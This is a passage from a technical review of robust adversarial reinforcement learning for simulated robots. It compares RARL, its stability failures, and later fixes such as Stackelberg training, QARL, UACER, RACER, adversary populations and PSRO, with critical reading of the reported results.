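According to the abstract, RARL outperforms the baseline even without the adversary. The results for the best policies support this only partly. RARL's best policy scored higher than the baseline's by 7% on HalfCheetah, 8% on Walker2d and about 3% on Ant, which was not one of the original five tasks. It scored about 1% lower on Hopper and Swimmer, and tied on the pendulum at what is probably the maximum score. The standard deviations don't show how reliable these gaps are, because they measure how much one policy's return varies, and the best of another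 50 policies might score quite differently.

The broader claim rests on averages over the 50 policies. RARL's average was higher on all four tasks for which the paper plots it (HalfCheetah, Swimmer, Hopper and Walker2d). On Hopper, RARL's returns also varied much less between policies. But its best Hopper policy was slightly worse than the baseline's best, so the higher average doesn't help someone who trains 50 policies and keeps only the best. The higher average must come from the other policies, probably because fewer of them failed.

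In an undated, small-scale reproduction with two other training algorithms, Virji, Alhosh and Lo also found average returns equal to or higher than the baseline's on three tasks.

These results are evidence of how reliably the training works, not of robustness to disturbance, because the test included no disturbance. It is unclear why an adversary would make training more reliable. Its pushes may force the protagonist into positions it wouldn't otherwise have tried, so it explores more and is less likely to settle for a poor gait. Random pushes might have the same effect.

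### Results under disturbance and changed conditions

In the second test, Pinto and colleagues froze each finished policy, trained an adversary against it and compared the two methods at each percentile. RARL's policies did better, which Pinto and colleagues attribute to earlier training against similar adversaries.

This test comes closest to measuring the worst case. It shows that ordinary TRPO policies are vulnerable to pushes of this kind, but gives weaker evidence that RARL's policies aren't, because a high return may just mean that the adversary didn't learn very well. It provides no evidence about pushes on other parts of the body.

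The third test removed the adversary and changed the robot's mass or the floor's friction. All the policies had trained with the simulator's standard settings. HalfCheetah's torso, for example, had a mass of 6.36 in training and between about 3 and 8 in the test. RARL's policies kept more of their return than the baseline's when either mass or friction changed. When Pinto and colleagues varied both together on Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL had the higher return for most combinations.

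These results support the hypothesis behind RARL, that a policy trained to withstand forces will also withstand changed physics, for the masses and frictions tested and on the tasks where these matter. Pinto and colleagues left Swimmer out of both tests and Ant out of the mass test because the changes hardly affected them. But a result that holds for "most combinations" does not establish worst-case performance. The benefit may also depend on where the adversary pushes. Vinitsky and colleagues later found no consistent gain from a single adversary that acts through the robot's motors, and they suspect that Pinto and colleagues' hand-picked points of attack explain the difference.

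### What the adversary learned to do

Pinto and colleagues also looked at the forces the adversary applies. When the pendulum's cart is still and the pole has begun to tilt, the adversary pushes the pole further in the direction of the tilt. When the cart is moving fast and the pole is vertical, the adversary pushes in the direction the cart is moving. This is harder to counter than a push against the motion, which the cart could answer by slowing down. To get back under a pole that is falling forwards, the cart has to speed up even more, and it may run out of track.

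On the hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally against the robot's motion while the foot is in the air, then pushes upward once the foot touches the ground, which reduces friction. A fixed force couldn't do both, and random forces would rarely do either at the right moment, so this gives some support to using a learned adversary.

Training against forces may also prepare a robot for a different floor. Friction depends on both the friction coefficient and how hard the foot presses on the ground, so halving the pressure reduces the grip about as much as halving the coefficient. By pushing on the foot to reduce this pressure, the hopper's adversary in effect made the floor slippery. This explains less well why hoppers trained with RARL also coped better with changes in torso mass, since a push on the foot is not much like a heavier torso. A policy that has learned to recover from slips may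 have more margin for errors of any kind, but the experiments didn't test this.

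## Keeping the training stable

Alternating training can fail to settle even when every update improves a player's result against its current opponent. A simple example is a game in which the protagonist sets a number x, the adversary sets a number y, and the return is f(x, y) = xy. The saddle point is (0, 0).

The gradient for x is y, and the gradient for y is x. The protagonist therefore moves x in the direction of y, while the adversary moves y against the direction of x. If both move at once with step size η, the new values are x + ηy and y − ηx, and

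(x + ηy)² + (y − ηx)² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²).

With η = 0.1, the squared distance from the saddle point grows by a factor of 1.01 at every step. Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, −0.1) and then (0.99, −0.2), spiralling outwards. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the saddle point as when they started.

When the players take turns updating, as in RARL, they no longer spiral outward, but they still circle the saddle point. The adversary now responds to the updated x, and x² + y² + 0.1xy stays constant. The players go around an ellipse about once every 63 rounds, at a distance of roughly 1 from the saddle point, and the return keeps swinging between about −0.5 and 0.5.

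Longer turns make the problem worse. In this game, the players diverge if each turn is longer than 20 updates of size 0.1. With 25 updates against a frozen opponent, for example, each turn amounts to one step of 2.5, and the distance grows about fourfold per round. Many games have some curvature that pulls the players inwards, so cycling isn't inevitable, but the alternating procedure does nothing to prevent it.

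### The linear-quadratic case

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL in a setting where theory supplies the exact saddle point. The state follows

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + Cw_t,

where u is the protagonist's control and w is the disturbance. In one dimension, the protagonist pays Qx² + R_u u² − R_w w² at each step and the adversary receives the same amount. This is the priced adversary of H-infinity control, with R_w as the price. Linear policies, u = −Kx and w = −Lx, are enough to reach the saddle point, so each player again learns one number. The state is multiplied by A − BK − CL at each step. If this factor lies outside the range from −1 to 1, the state grows without limit, the cost is no longer defined and training can't continue.

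Their main example has A = 2.7, B = −0.45, C = −0.15, Q = 1, R_u = 1 and R_w = 2.0736. The factor is then 2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L, and the saddle point is at K = −5.4957 and L = 0.8834.

A bad starting point is enough to make the training fail. With K = −4.6 and no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the system is stable. But when the adversary trains against this K, L climbs until the system becomes unstable. The adversary has no best response here, because extra disturbance always adds more to its reward than the penalty takes away. The problem can be detected in advance by computing the H-infinity gain, scaled by the disturbance penalty. Zhang, Hu and Başar call a controller robustly stabilising if this gain is below 1, and for this controller it is 1.33. In this example, any K between about −8.2 and −3.8 stabilises the undisturbed system, but only values between about −6.7 and −4.9 are robustly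 stabilising.

A bad schedule can also ruin training that starts from a good point. With K = −6.6, the gain is 0.95, and with turns of 100 updates the adversary converges to its best response, L = −2.56. The protagonist then trains against this frozen adversary and, if its turn is long enough, destabilises the system. This happens because the adversary's penalty, which counts in the protagonist's favour, is about 13.6 per unit of x², while the protagonist's own penalty is 1 + K² per unit. Once K has risen above about −3.5, a larger state raises the protagonist's payoff, so the protagonist lets the state grow.

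Their remedy is a double loop in which the adversary trains to a full best response after each small update by the protagonist. Zhang, Hu and Başar prove that if the first K is robustly stabilising and the protagonist's steps are small enough, every later K is also robustly stabilising, and K converges to its saddle-point value at a rate of order 1/N over N updates. If the first K isn't robustly stabilising, they adjust it to lower its gain before adversarial training starts. With this adjustment, the run from K = −4.6, which had previously failed, reached the saddle point even when the protagonist and adversary took turns of one update each.

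The theorem covers only the double loop. In simulations, single-update turns and simultaneous updates also tended to work from robustly stabilising starts, but some schedules with longer adversary turns failed even from those. The analysis also assumes exact gradients and linear dynamics, and a reviewer pointed out in the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper that few systems are linear everywhere. A neural-network walker has no gain that an engineer can easily check. But a simulated walker that falls can start a new run, so instability is less final. In deep reinforcement learning, the starting policy and turn lengths are both worth testing, though the exact thresholds don't carry over.

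### Signs of trouble

When the saddle point is unknown, a designer has to judge stability from the training record. Oscillating returns are the obvious warning, but they need to be compared with the oscillation in ordinary training, which has no adversary. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested each protagonist every five rounds under changed masses and frictions, and averaged the percentage drops between successive tests. On a hopping task, the average drop was 30% for RARL and 33% for ordinary training. On a running task with the cheetah robot, it was 6.9% for RARL and 4.5% for ordinary training.

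An adversary that stops improving is harder to notice, because the protagonist's rising return looks like success. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* that zero-sum training doesn't guarantee that the adversary keeps improving, so the protagonist may overfit to a weak one. The adversary can also become too strong, so that the protagonist trains mostly on failures. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) observes that when a system is hard to stabilise, learning a powerful adversary is easier than learning a stable controller.

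Training against too strong an adversary can also make the protagonist over-cautious. It may give up speed, or stop attempting the task, to avoid the worst outcomes. One sign of this is that it scores well below an ordinarily trained agent in the undisturbed environment, although an agent that failed to learn would also score badly.

A weak adversary inflates the return and can also lead the protagonist to prefer the wrong action. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) illustrates this with a small game in which the protagonist chooses between a safe action worth 8 and a risky one. After the risky action, one reply by the adversary leads to a payoff of 15, and the other to an average of 6, provided the protagonist plays well afterwards. The risky action therefore looks better than the safe one against an adversary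 that replies at random, where it averages 10.5, but it is worth only 6 against a competent adversary.

### Anticipating the adversary's reply

Ordinary gradient updates treat the opponent as fixed. In a Stackelberg game, a model from economics, a leader commits first and a follower then makes its best reply, so the leader has to plan for that reply. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, make the protagonist the leader. If θ stands for its network weights and ψ for the adversary's, its update follows

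df/dθ = ∂f/∂θ + (dψ/dθ)(∂f/∂ψ).

The first term is the usual gradient. The second estimates how the adversary will respond to a change in θ and how much that response will reduce the agent's return. Computing the second term requires dividing by the curvature of the adversary's objective, so Huang and colleagues add a constant to the curvature in case it is zero.

In the game f = xy, with the constant set to 1, the protagonist's update direction changes from y to y − x. The extra −x pulls the protagonist towards the solution. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the players now spiral inwards, and their squared distance from the solution shrinks by about 9% per step on average.

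Huang and colleagues also change the adversary's objective. They train a third agent, the oracle, to do as well as it can in the environment that the adversary creates. The adversary then maximises

α × (−protagonist's return) + (1 − α) × (oracle's return).

At α = 1 the game is zero-sum. At α = 0.5 the adversary is trained to maximize the gap between the protagonist's performance and the oracle's, which represents what is achievable. If the adversary makes the task impossible, the oracle fails too and the gap closes, so this objective favors keeping the task solvable. The drawback is that the protagonist no longer trains for the plain worst case.

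In one experiment, a car merges onto a highway while the adversary controls the aggressiveness of another vehicle. In zero-sum training, with three adversary updates for each protagonist update, the adversary learned within about 20 iterations to block the lane completely. The protagonist's reward fell to the lowest possible value and stayed there. With the Stackelberg method and α = 0.5, the protagonist learned to merge and then move straight to the far lane. It also had much higher average rewards when the other vehicle's aggressiveness ranged from 0 to 10.

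That comparison changes the objective and the update rule together. A second experiment, on landing a simulated spacecraft whose engine commands arrive late, tests them separately. With α held at 0.5, the Stackelberg update gave steadier training than either standard alternating schedule. When α was varied, only a narrow range worked well. Landings were robust at 0.4 and 0.5, but agents were over-cautious at 0.6 and 1 and fragile at 0. Huang and colleagues trained five policies per method. Their update needs second derivatives, and the computation for these grows with the square of the number of network weights, so it would be computationally demanding for large networks.

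### Starting with an irrational adversary

Another approach is to make the game easy at first. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) introduces quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), in which the adversary starts by acting at random and gradually gets better at choosing harmful actions. QARL adds the entropy of each player's policy, a measure of its randomness, to that player's objective. The adversary's policy then follows the same exponential formula as in ADV-0, the driving system, but without a traffic model to make some actions more likely than others. The temperature τ again controls how strongly the adversary favours harmful actions.

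When both players follow policies of this form, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium, a version of the Nash equilibrium for players who make mistakes. When the temperature τ is very high, the protagonist faces an ordinary learning problem with random disturbance. As τ approaches zero, the problem becomes the full zero-sum game. Lowering τ gradually is meant to let a protagonist that is already near a good solution follow it as the game gets harder.

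QARL automatically controls how fast the temperature falls. It draws temperatures from a distribution and shifts that distribution towards lower values in limited steps, while checking that the protagonist's performance stays above a set minimum. In Wu and colleagues' listed settings for their re-runs, the average temperature starts at 0.05 and has a target of 0.001. At 0.05, the adversary's play is effectively random only if different pushes earn similar returns, so the adversary may start out more capable than the theory suggests.

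### Steadier estimates of future return

Reddi and colleagues train both players with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm in which a second network, the critic, estimates the return that will follow each action. The policy learns from these estimates, so its updates get worse when a changing adversary makes the estimates unreliable. SAC normally trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation.

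UACER uses five critics for each player and replaces the minimum with

mean of the estimates + β × their standard deviation.

The weight β starts at 1 and falls to about 0.19 by the end of training. If the critics estimate 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14, the combined value is 13.6 at first and 12.3 at the end, whereas their minimum is 10. Early in training, the players therefore favour actions for which the critics' estimates differ, which encourages exploration. Different starting weights and randomly chosen activation functions help keep the critics from becoming identical.

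Wu and colleagues prove that the combined estimate approaches the true value as β approaches zero, but they assume that each critic is correct on average, which may not hold while the adversary keeps changing. They also claim that UACER inherits guaranteed convergence to a Nash equilibrium from earlier methods, including RARL, but the linear-quadratic failures show that RARL has no such guarantee.

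In their tests, going back to SAC's minimum hurt performance more than removing any other component. Performance improved as they added critics, up to about five, with little or no gain after that. They didn't test the same ensemble without an adversary, so UACER's advantage may come from a better version of SAC and have little to do with adversarial instability.

### Holding back when the robot is already failing

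RACER, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2026, changes both the adversary's reward and the critics. The adversary receives −(r + R(s)), where r is the protagonist's reward and R(s) is a measure of risk. For the walker, R(s) rises when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when the body tilts, or when the speed exceeds 2. The adversary therefore loses reward when the walker is close to falling, and may gain by letting it recover. This is meant to avoid filling the training data with falls from which the protagonist learns little. On the walker, weakening the attack in risky states gave higher returns than strengthening it there.

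This use of "risk" differs from an older one in control theory, where a risk-sensitive agent maximises an exponential function of its return. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* relies on that problem being equivalent to a zero-sum game with an imagined adversary. RACER instead describes failure with thresholds set by hand, and its game is not zero-sum because R(s) appears only in the adversary's reward.

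RACER's other change penalises disagreement between SAC's two critics, since taking the lower of two very different estimates makes the policy too pessimistic. The penalty is

(q₀ − q₁)² / 4(S + δ),

where q₀ and q₁ are the estimates, S is their average size and δ is a tiny constant. Wu and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.0001. If the estimates are 10 and 14 and the target is 12, the weighted penalty is about 0.00003, while the ordinary error term is 8. It is hard to see how so small a term could matter much. When they varied the multiplier, the walker's score went from 239 at 0.00001 to 264 at 0.0001, then to 205 at 0.001 and 216 at 0.01. With standard deviations of about 50 over five runs, this looks more like chance than a trend.

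### Results on shared tasks

The 2025 and 2026 papers both test each trained protagonist against a new adversary trained to oppose it. They report identical figures for RARL and QARL on the two tasks they share. The table combines their mean returns over five runs.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER | UACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 | 342 ± 8 |
| Cheetah-Run | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 | 313 ± 30 |
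| Hopper-Hop | 14 ± 16 | 9 ± 8 | – | 97 ± 17 |
| Hopper-Stand | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 | – |
| Cartpole-Swingup Sparse | 107 ± 183 | 111 ± 189 | – | 335 ± 7 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 | – |

The UACER paper reports the ± figures as standard errors, but the RACER paper reports the same figures as standard deviations. If they are standard errors, the standard deviation across runs is more than twice the figure in the table.

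Reddi and colleagues report that QARL outperforms RARL across several tasks, but these re-runs show no clear difference between the two. QARL's scores also dropped more than RARL's between successive evaluations on three of the four tasks in the UACER paper. UACER's lead on Hopper-Hop is convincing under either reading of the error figures, though its score of 97 is low for a task with a maximum of 500. On Cheetah-Run, its lead over QARL is well within the variation between runs, and its training was less steady than RARL's or ordinary SAC's. RACER has the highest mean on all four of its tasks, but with only five runs, those margins could be due to chance. The RACER paper doesn't compare RACER with UACER, which has the higher mean on both shared tasks.

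### An attacker with its own goal

Zhang, Cao and colleagues trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, against an attacker that receives its own reward when the robot falls, tilts or wobbles. The attacker maximises the value of that reward minus the value of the robot's task reward, while the robot trains only on its task reward. Separate value estimates for the two rewards are meant to keep the attacker improving where a zero-sum attacker, which receives only the negative of the robot's reward, might stall.

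The attacker can distort the robot's observations, its terrain map, its chosen actions and its joint torques. At each step it also decides whether to attack, and incurs a fixed penalty each time it does. This penalty teaches it to wait until the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run it did not disturb the robot on flat ground, then caused a fall with a few disturbances as the robot reached some stairs. An attacker that acts at every step teaches the robot to be permanently cautious. As the permitted disturbance grew, robots trained against such an attacker did worse in undisturbed simulation than robots trained with domain randomisation. The penalty needs tuning, since performance peaked at a value of 0.1.

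In simulation, the adversarially trained policies succeeded 95.7% of the time under attack, while policies trained with domain randomisation always failed. Zhang, Cao and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new attacker for each policy, so the 95.7% may have been measured against an attacker the policy had already faced in training. The tests on the physical robot avoid this problem. Compared with domain randomisation, adversarial training raised the success rate in 20 trials on each terrain from 55% to 90% on slopes, from 45% to 85% on stairs, from 70% to 90% on both gravel and sand, and from 80% to 95% on grass. These large gains support adversarial training with selective attacks, but the comparison didn't include a zero-sum attacker, so they leave open whether the non-zero-sum objective contributed anything.

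### Training budgets and independent tests

| Repair | Training budget in the comparisons | Results from another group |
|---|---|---|
| Stackelberg training | Same learning rate; extra oracle agent and second derivatives | None |
| QARL | Equal rounds and episodes in the re-runs by Wu and colleagues | Yes, from Wu and colleagues |
| UACER | Equal rounds and episodes; five critics instead of two | None |
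| RACER | Equal rounds and episodes | None |
| Humanoid attacker | Not reported | None |

The last column covers only the papers discussed here. The equal budgets were 200 rounds of five episodes per agent, so the methods had similar amounts of simulated experience but not equal computation, since UACER updates more critics on the same data. Wu and colleagues reply that the critics can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the computation. Someone with a fixed amount of computation could instead use it for more RARL runs and keep the best policy, but none of these papers compares its fix with that option.

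## Training against several adversaries instead of one

Even when training with one adversary goes well, the protagonist may learn to handle only that adversary. A small game, adapted from an example by Vinitsky and colleagues, shows how this happens. A robot has to walk east across open ground. In each episode, the adversary picks a steady wind from the north or the south, and the robot either leans into one of these or walks carefully.

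| Robot | North wind | South wind | Worst case | Average over an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans north | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Leans south | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Walks carefully | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Careful walking has the best worst-case result, but it is never the best response to a predictable wind. Suppose the robot and the adversary take turns training, each until it reaches a best response to the other. Against a north wind, the robot learns to lean north. The adversary switches to a south wind, the robot learns to lean south, and the adversary switches back. Careful walking never appears in this cycle. Even a robot that started with careful walking would abandon it on its first turn, because leaning into the current wind scores 10.

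The robot needs to meet both winds in the same round of training. If the wind comes from the north in a fraction p of episodes, leaning north scores 10p on average and leaning south scores 10(1 − p). Careful walking scores 7 in either wind, so it beats both ways of leaning when p is between 0.3 and 0.7. With an even mix of winds, leaning either way averages 5. Max-min is 7 and min-max is 10 if the adversary must choose one wind, but both are 7 if it can randomise.

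A single neural-network adversary can randomise, but usually not in a useful way. Standard policies for continuous control draw a new force from a bell curve at every step. If the curve is narrow, the robot can learn to cancel the force. If it is wide and centred on zero, the gusts mostly cancel each other. Over 100 steps, gusts of strength 1 from random sides typically produce a net push of about 10, while a steady wind of the same strength produces 100. Neither adversary prepares the robot for a strong wind that lasts the whole episode and could come from either side.

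### Sampling an adversary for each episode

Robustness via adversary populations (RAP), the method Vinitsky and colleagues propose, trains one protagonist with n adversaries, each with its own network and random starting weights. At the start of each episode, the program picks one adversary at random, with equal probabilities, and that adversary acts until the episode ends. After each batch of episodes, all the players update by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that, like TRPO, limits how far one update can change a policy. The protagonist learns from every episode, and each adversary learns only from the episodes in which it acted. The objective is

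max over μ of min over ν₁, …, νₙ of (J(μ, ν₁) + … + J(μ, νₙ)) / n.

Each adversary affects only its own term in the sum. If every adversary were a true best response, each term would equal the worst-case return W(μ), and so would the average. In principle, RAP therefore has the same target policy as training with one adversary. Any advantage must come from the search, during which the adversaries are imperfect and differ from one another.

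RAP doesn't reward the adversaries for being different. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noise in the updates to make them differ, and argue that if a protagonist overfits to one adversary, another can exploit it. In the wind game, this randomness would often be enough. If three adversaries pick their winds at random, they split two to one in three cases out of four, and leaning into the more common wind then scores only 6.7. But when the robot leans north, every adversary gains by switching to a south wind, and if they all switch together, they cycle just as a single adversary does.

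### The swap test

Vinitsky and colleagues measured overfitting by repeating the training with different random seeds and then swapping the adversaries between runs. Agents trained with one adversary did well against their own but very badly against adversaries from other seeds. This weakness could not be seen in their return at the end of training, the figure a paper would normally report. Agents trained with three adversaries held up against the adversaries from other runs.

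The swapped adversaries had the same limits as the original ones, so they belonged to the perturbation class, and the low scores show that the single-adversary agents had a low worst-case return. The other agents' good scores are weaker evidence about their worst-case return. Each score is an average over three adversaries, which could hide one bad result, and none of the swapped adversaries had trained against the agent it faced. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares the strongest 5% of attacker settings for each of several defences and finds little overlap, so an adversary taken from another run may well miss an agent's weakness.

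In testing, single-adversary agents also faced only adversaries that had trained alone, while three-adversary agents faced only adversaries that had trained in threes. If adversaries trained in threes are weaker, the three-adversary agents had an easier test.

### Results under changed friction

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested their agents without an adversary but with altered physics. For each robot they made eight held-out tests, each giving some parts of the body or floor a high friction coefficient and the rest a low one. They compared RAP with plain PPO, single-adversary training and domain randomisation, and trained ten agents with each method. The table gives each method's average return over the eight tests, the change from plain PPO, and the lowest average return on any one test.

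| Task | Measure | Plain PPO | One adversary | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Average | 472 | 913 (+93%) | 1,598 (+238%) | 1,565 (+231%) | 1,636 (+246%) |
| Hopper | Lowest | 410 | 490 | 600 | 580 | 1,560 |
| Half-Cheetah | Average | 5,592 | 5,664 (+1.3%) | 6,046 (+8.1%) | 6,406 (+14.6%) | 3,656 (−35%) |
| Half-Cheetah | Lowest | 4,400 | 5,110 | 4,960 | 5,560 | 2,800 |
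| Ant | Average | 2,908 | 3,206 (+10.2%) | 3,272 (+12.5%) | 3,203 (+10.2%) | 3,613 (+24.3%) |
| Ant | Lowest | 130 | 420 | 210 | 160 | 700 |

Training against three adversaries gave better average results than training against one on every robot, though on Ant the difference was tiny and five adversaries did no better than one. Domain randomisation had the best average on Hopper and Ant and the worst on Half-Cheetah.

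The methods rank differently by lowest score. On Hopper, RAP with three adversaries has almost the same average as domain randomisation, but its agents scored about 2,200 on five tests and about 600 on the other three, where plain PPO scored about 560. Domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, so it is clearly the better choice for someone who cares about the worst of these conditions. On Ant, training against a single adversary gave a higher lowest score than training against three or five, but returns vary so much between runs that this may be chance.

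Results for a single adversary also depend heavily on the test. On Hopper's validation set, which scales the torso's mass and all the friction coefficients together, training against one adversary lowered the average return by 7.4%, from 1,182 to 1,094, while training against three raised it by 73%. On the held-out tests, which use mixed frictions, the same kind of single-adversary training looks very helpful.

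Domain randomisation's failure on Half-Cheetah is surprising, since it had the advantage of training on masses and frictions drawn from the validation ranges. The friction multiplier ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, and the agents learned to do well on very slippery surfaces at the expense of the rest, a trade-off that training for average performance allows. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to 0.5 to 1.5, domain randomisation became the most robust method. The trade-off can't fully explain the failure, though, because the agents averaged 3,864 even on the validation set, which covers their training range, compared with 5,659 for plain PPO. They did poorly on the average they were trained to maximise, so Vinitsky and colleagues partly blame difficulties in the optimisation.

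They see it as an advantage that RAP doesn't require a designer to choose such ranges, though it still requires a limit on the adversaries' strength.

### Whether the adversaries are just weaker

Vinitsky and colleagues tried populations of up to eleven adversaries on Hopper. The average return on the held-out tests rose until there were three adversaries, then generally declined. They kept the total amount of simulated experience constant, with 100,000 steps per batch, so each of three adversaries learned from about 33,000 steps and each of eleven from about 9,000. Undertrained adversaries are easy to beat, and the protagonist may learn tricks that work only on them. This could plausibly explain the decline, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of smaller batches from other effects of a larger population.

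The same concern applies to three adversaries, which may have done less damage in the swap test only because each had a third of the training. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the gains under changed friction point to a real improvement. Those gains are decent evidence on Hopper but weak evidence on Ant. Changed friction also probably lies outside the perturbation class, so results under it can't show how the agents would do against a strong adversary inside that class. They also suggest nearly the opposite explanation for RAP's results, that several adversaries make it more likely that at least one is strong.

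A fairer comparison gives every agent an opponent trained specifically against it. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, did this with populations of ten and with forces on the robot's body, as in RARL. On Hopper with TRPO, agents trained against a RAP population had a normalised return of 0.70, compared with 0.54 for those trained against one adversary and 0.42 for those trained without any. With PPO, the population's 0.68 was well below the single adversary's 0.88 and close to the 0.65 achieved without an adversary. A rival group ran RAP here, perhaps with less careful tuning, but the results rule out any simple claim that several adversaries are better than one.

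These results also help test the suspicion that RARL's single adversary helped because Pinto and colleagues picked its points of attack by hand. If so, one adversary should help reliably when it pushes on the body. It helped on Hopper under both algorithms and on Walker2d under PPO, where the return rose from 0.30 to 0.51. On Walker2d under TRPO it made little difference (0.36 without an adversary and 0.34 with one). The points of attack may matter, but they don't seem to be the full explanation.

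Dong and colleagues think RAP gives too little weight to the worst adversaries because it averages over all of them. Their method, ROLAH, keeps ten adversaries, ranks them by the protagonist's return against each, and updates only the worst three. It then ranks them again and trains the protagonist against the new worst three. On Hopper, ROLAH scored 0.84 with TRPO and 0.87 with PPO. Updating all ten adversaries lowered the TRPO score to 0.63, though scores varied a lot between runs.

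Dong and colleagues present the average over the worst three adversaries as a way to avoid over-cautious policies. With perfect adversaries it would make no difference, for the same reason as in RAP. All ten would be best responses, so the average over any three would again be W(μ). The objective is milder only because the adversaries haven't finished learning.

Dong and colleagues' theory helps explain why the adversaries need to learn. Suppose one in a hundred possible adversaries is nearly as damaging as the worst. A designer who drew fixed adversaries at random would need about 300 for a 95% chance of including at least one of these. With ten, the chance would be less than 10%. Dong and colleagues also claim that a carefully spaced set of fixed adversaries could be small, but the theorem they cite gives only a minimum size for the set.

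A single adversary might be able to replace a population if it could commit to a random choice for a whole episode. Vinitsky and colleagues raise this as an open question. The adversary in the ADV-0 driving system works this way, drawing one path per scene. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* tests a version of the system that still favours damaging paths but never updates the traffic model that proposes them. Agents trained with this version crashed in 26% of test scenes, compared with 24% for the full system and 32% for agents trained on replayed traffic. Most of the improvement therefore came from sampling among damaging paths rather than from further training of the adversary. The experiment didn't include a population of adversaries, so it can't show that a single adversary is enough.

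### Chains and pools of earlier opponents

A population can also consist of opponents from earlier in the same training run. *Does DQN really learn?* (He, Rammohan and colleagues, 2022) tests this on the Atari game Pong with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network. A standard DQN agent trains only against the game's built-in player. It finds a "kill shot" towards the top or bottom of the screen that the built-in player can't return, and it has little reason to learn anything else.

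He and colleagues compared two alternatives in which an agent plays frozen copies of earlier agents. The first, Chainer, begins with a standard DQN agent, and each later agent plays only its immediate predecessor. Once an agent averages more than 15 over ten matches to 21 points, the program freezes it and starts training a successor from its weights. In the second, Pool, the program saves a copy of the agent every 250,000 steps, keeps the latest five, and regularly picks a new opponent from these at random.

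They then froze each agent and trained a new opponent to beat it. The opponent reached the maximum score of 21 against the standard agent within about a million steps. Agents from both methods were harder to beat, later ones more so than earlier ones. They also won easily against the standard agent, with average scores of 20 for the seventh agent in the chain and 20.4 for the pool agent after 25 million steps, although the standard agent had trained for 45 million. This match is a better test of Pool than of Chainer, because the standard agent was Chainer's first training opponent and Pool had never played against it.

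He and colleagues also tried to predict where the ball would land from the activity in each network's last layer, using a linear model. The model explained 41% of the variation for the standard agent, 55% for Pool and 57% for Chainer. This suggests that varied opponents led the networks to represent more of the game itself. Neither Pool nor Chainer is clearly better than the other, and the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs.

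In the wind game, a chain of best responses would cycle, whereas a pool would keep both winds in training. Results from a simulated wind farm don't follow this pattern. In *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to angle two turbines so that the front one's wake interferes less with the one behind. The adversary falsifies the sensor readings, for example by shifting the measured wind direction by up to 10 degrees. The researchers compared a chain, a pool of all earlier adversaries plus random noise, and simultaneous training of one controller and one adversary.

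The best controller from the chain had the highest worst case. Against the strongest adversaries from all three methods, it always produced at least 7.9% more power than turbines that simply face the wind. A controller trained only on random sensor noise lost 39% in its worst case. But later controllers in the chain lost some of what earlier ones had learned. The sixth did badly under ordinary sensor noise, and the ninth with accurate sensors. The best controller was the seventh. Quick and colleagues selected it for its high average against the trained adversaries, and its worst case was measured against some of the same adversaries, so that figure is probably too favorable. They warn that other training seeds would almost certainly give different results.

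### Training against a calculated mix

RAP and Pool choose opponents with equal probability, whether or not the game requires it. Policy space response oracles (PSRO) calculates the probabilities instead. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes PSRO as a generalisation of double oracle, an older algorithm from game theory. Each player keeps a collection of policies. As *COvolve* (2026) describes the procedure, PSRO plays every policy in one collection against every policy in the other and records the results in a payoff table. It uses the table to calculate a mix of policies for each player, often the table's Nash equilibrium. Each player then trains a best response to the opponent's mix and adds it to its own collection.

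This procedure finds careful walking in the wind game. Suppose the robot starts with only a policy that leans north, and the adversary with only a north wind. The adversary adds a south wind, and the robot then adds a policy that leans south. At the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two game, each player mixes its two policies evenly, and the robot scores 5 on average. Careful walking scores 7 against an even mix of winds, so the robot adds it next, and after that neither player can improve.

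The number of games to simulate grows quickly, because two collections of 20 policies already make 400 pairings. In *Simulation-Free PSRO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify these games as the main bottleneck. Their version avoids them and limits the number of opponents it keeps, and they report lower exploitability than existing methods. Others simplify the choice of opponent. *PoolFlip* (2025) trains a defender for a computer-security game and favours the attackers it performs worst against, while *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) samples uniformly from a frozen pool of earlier opponents. *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining* (2026) uses tournaments of tag, in which simulated robots learned to lunge, dodge and dive. Some of their odder movements may exploit errors in how the simulator handles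 contact, which would make them useless on a real robot.

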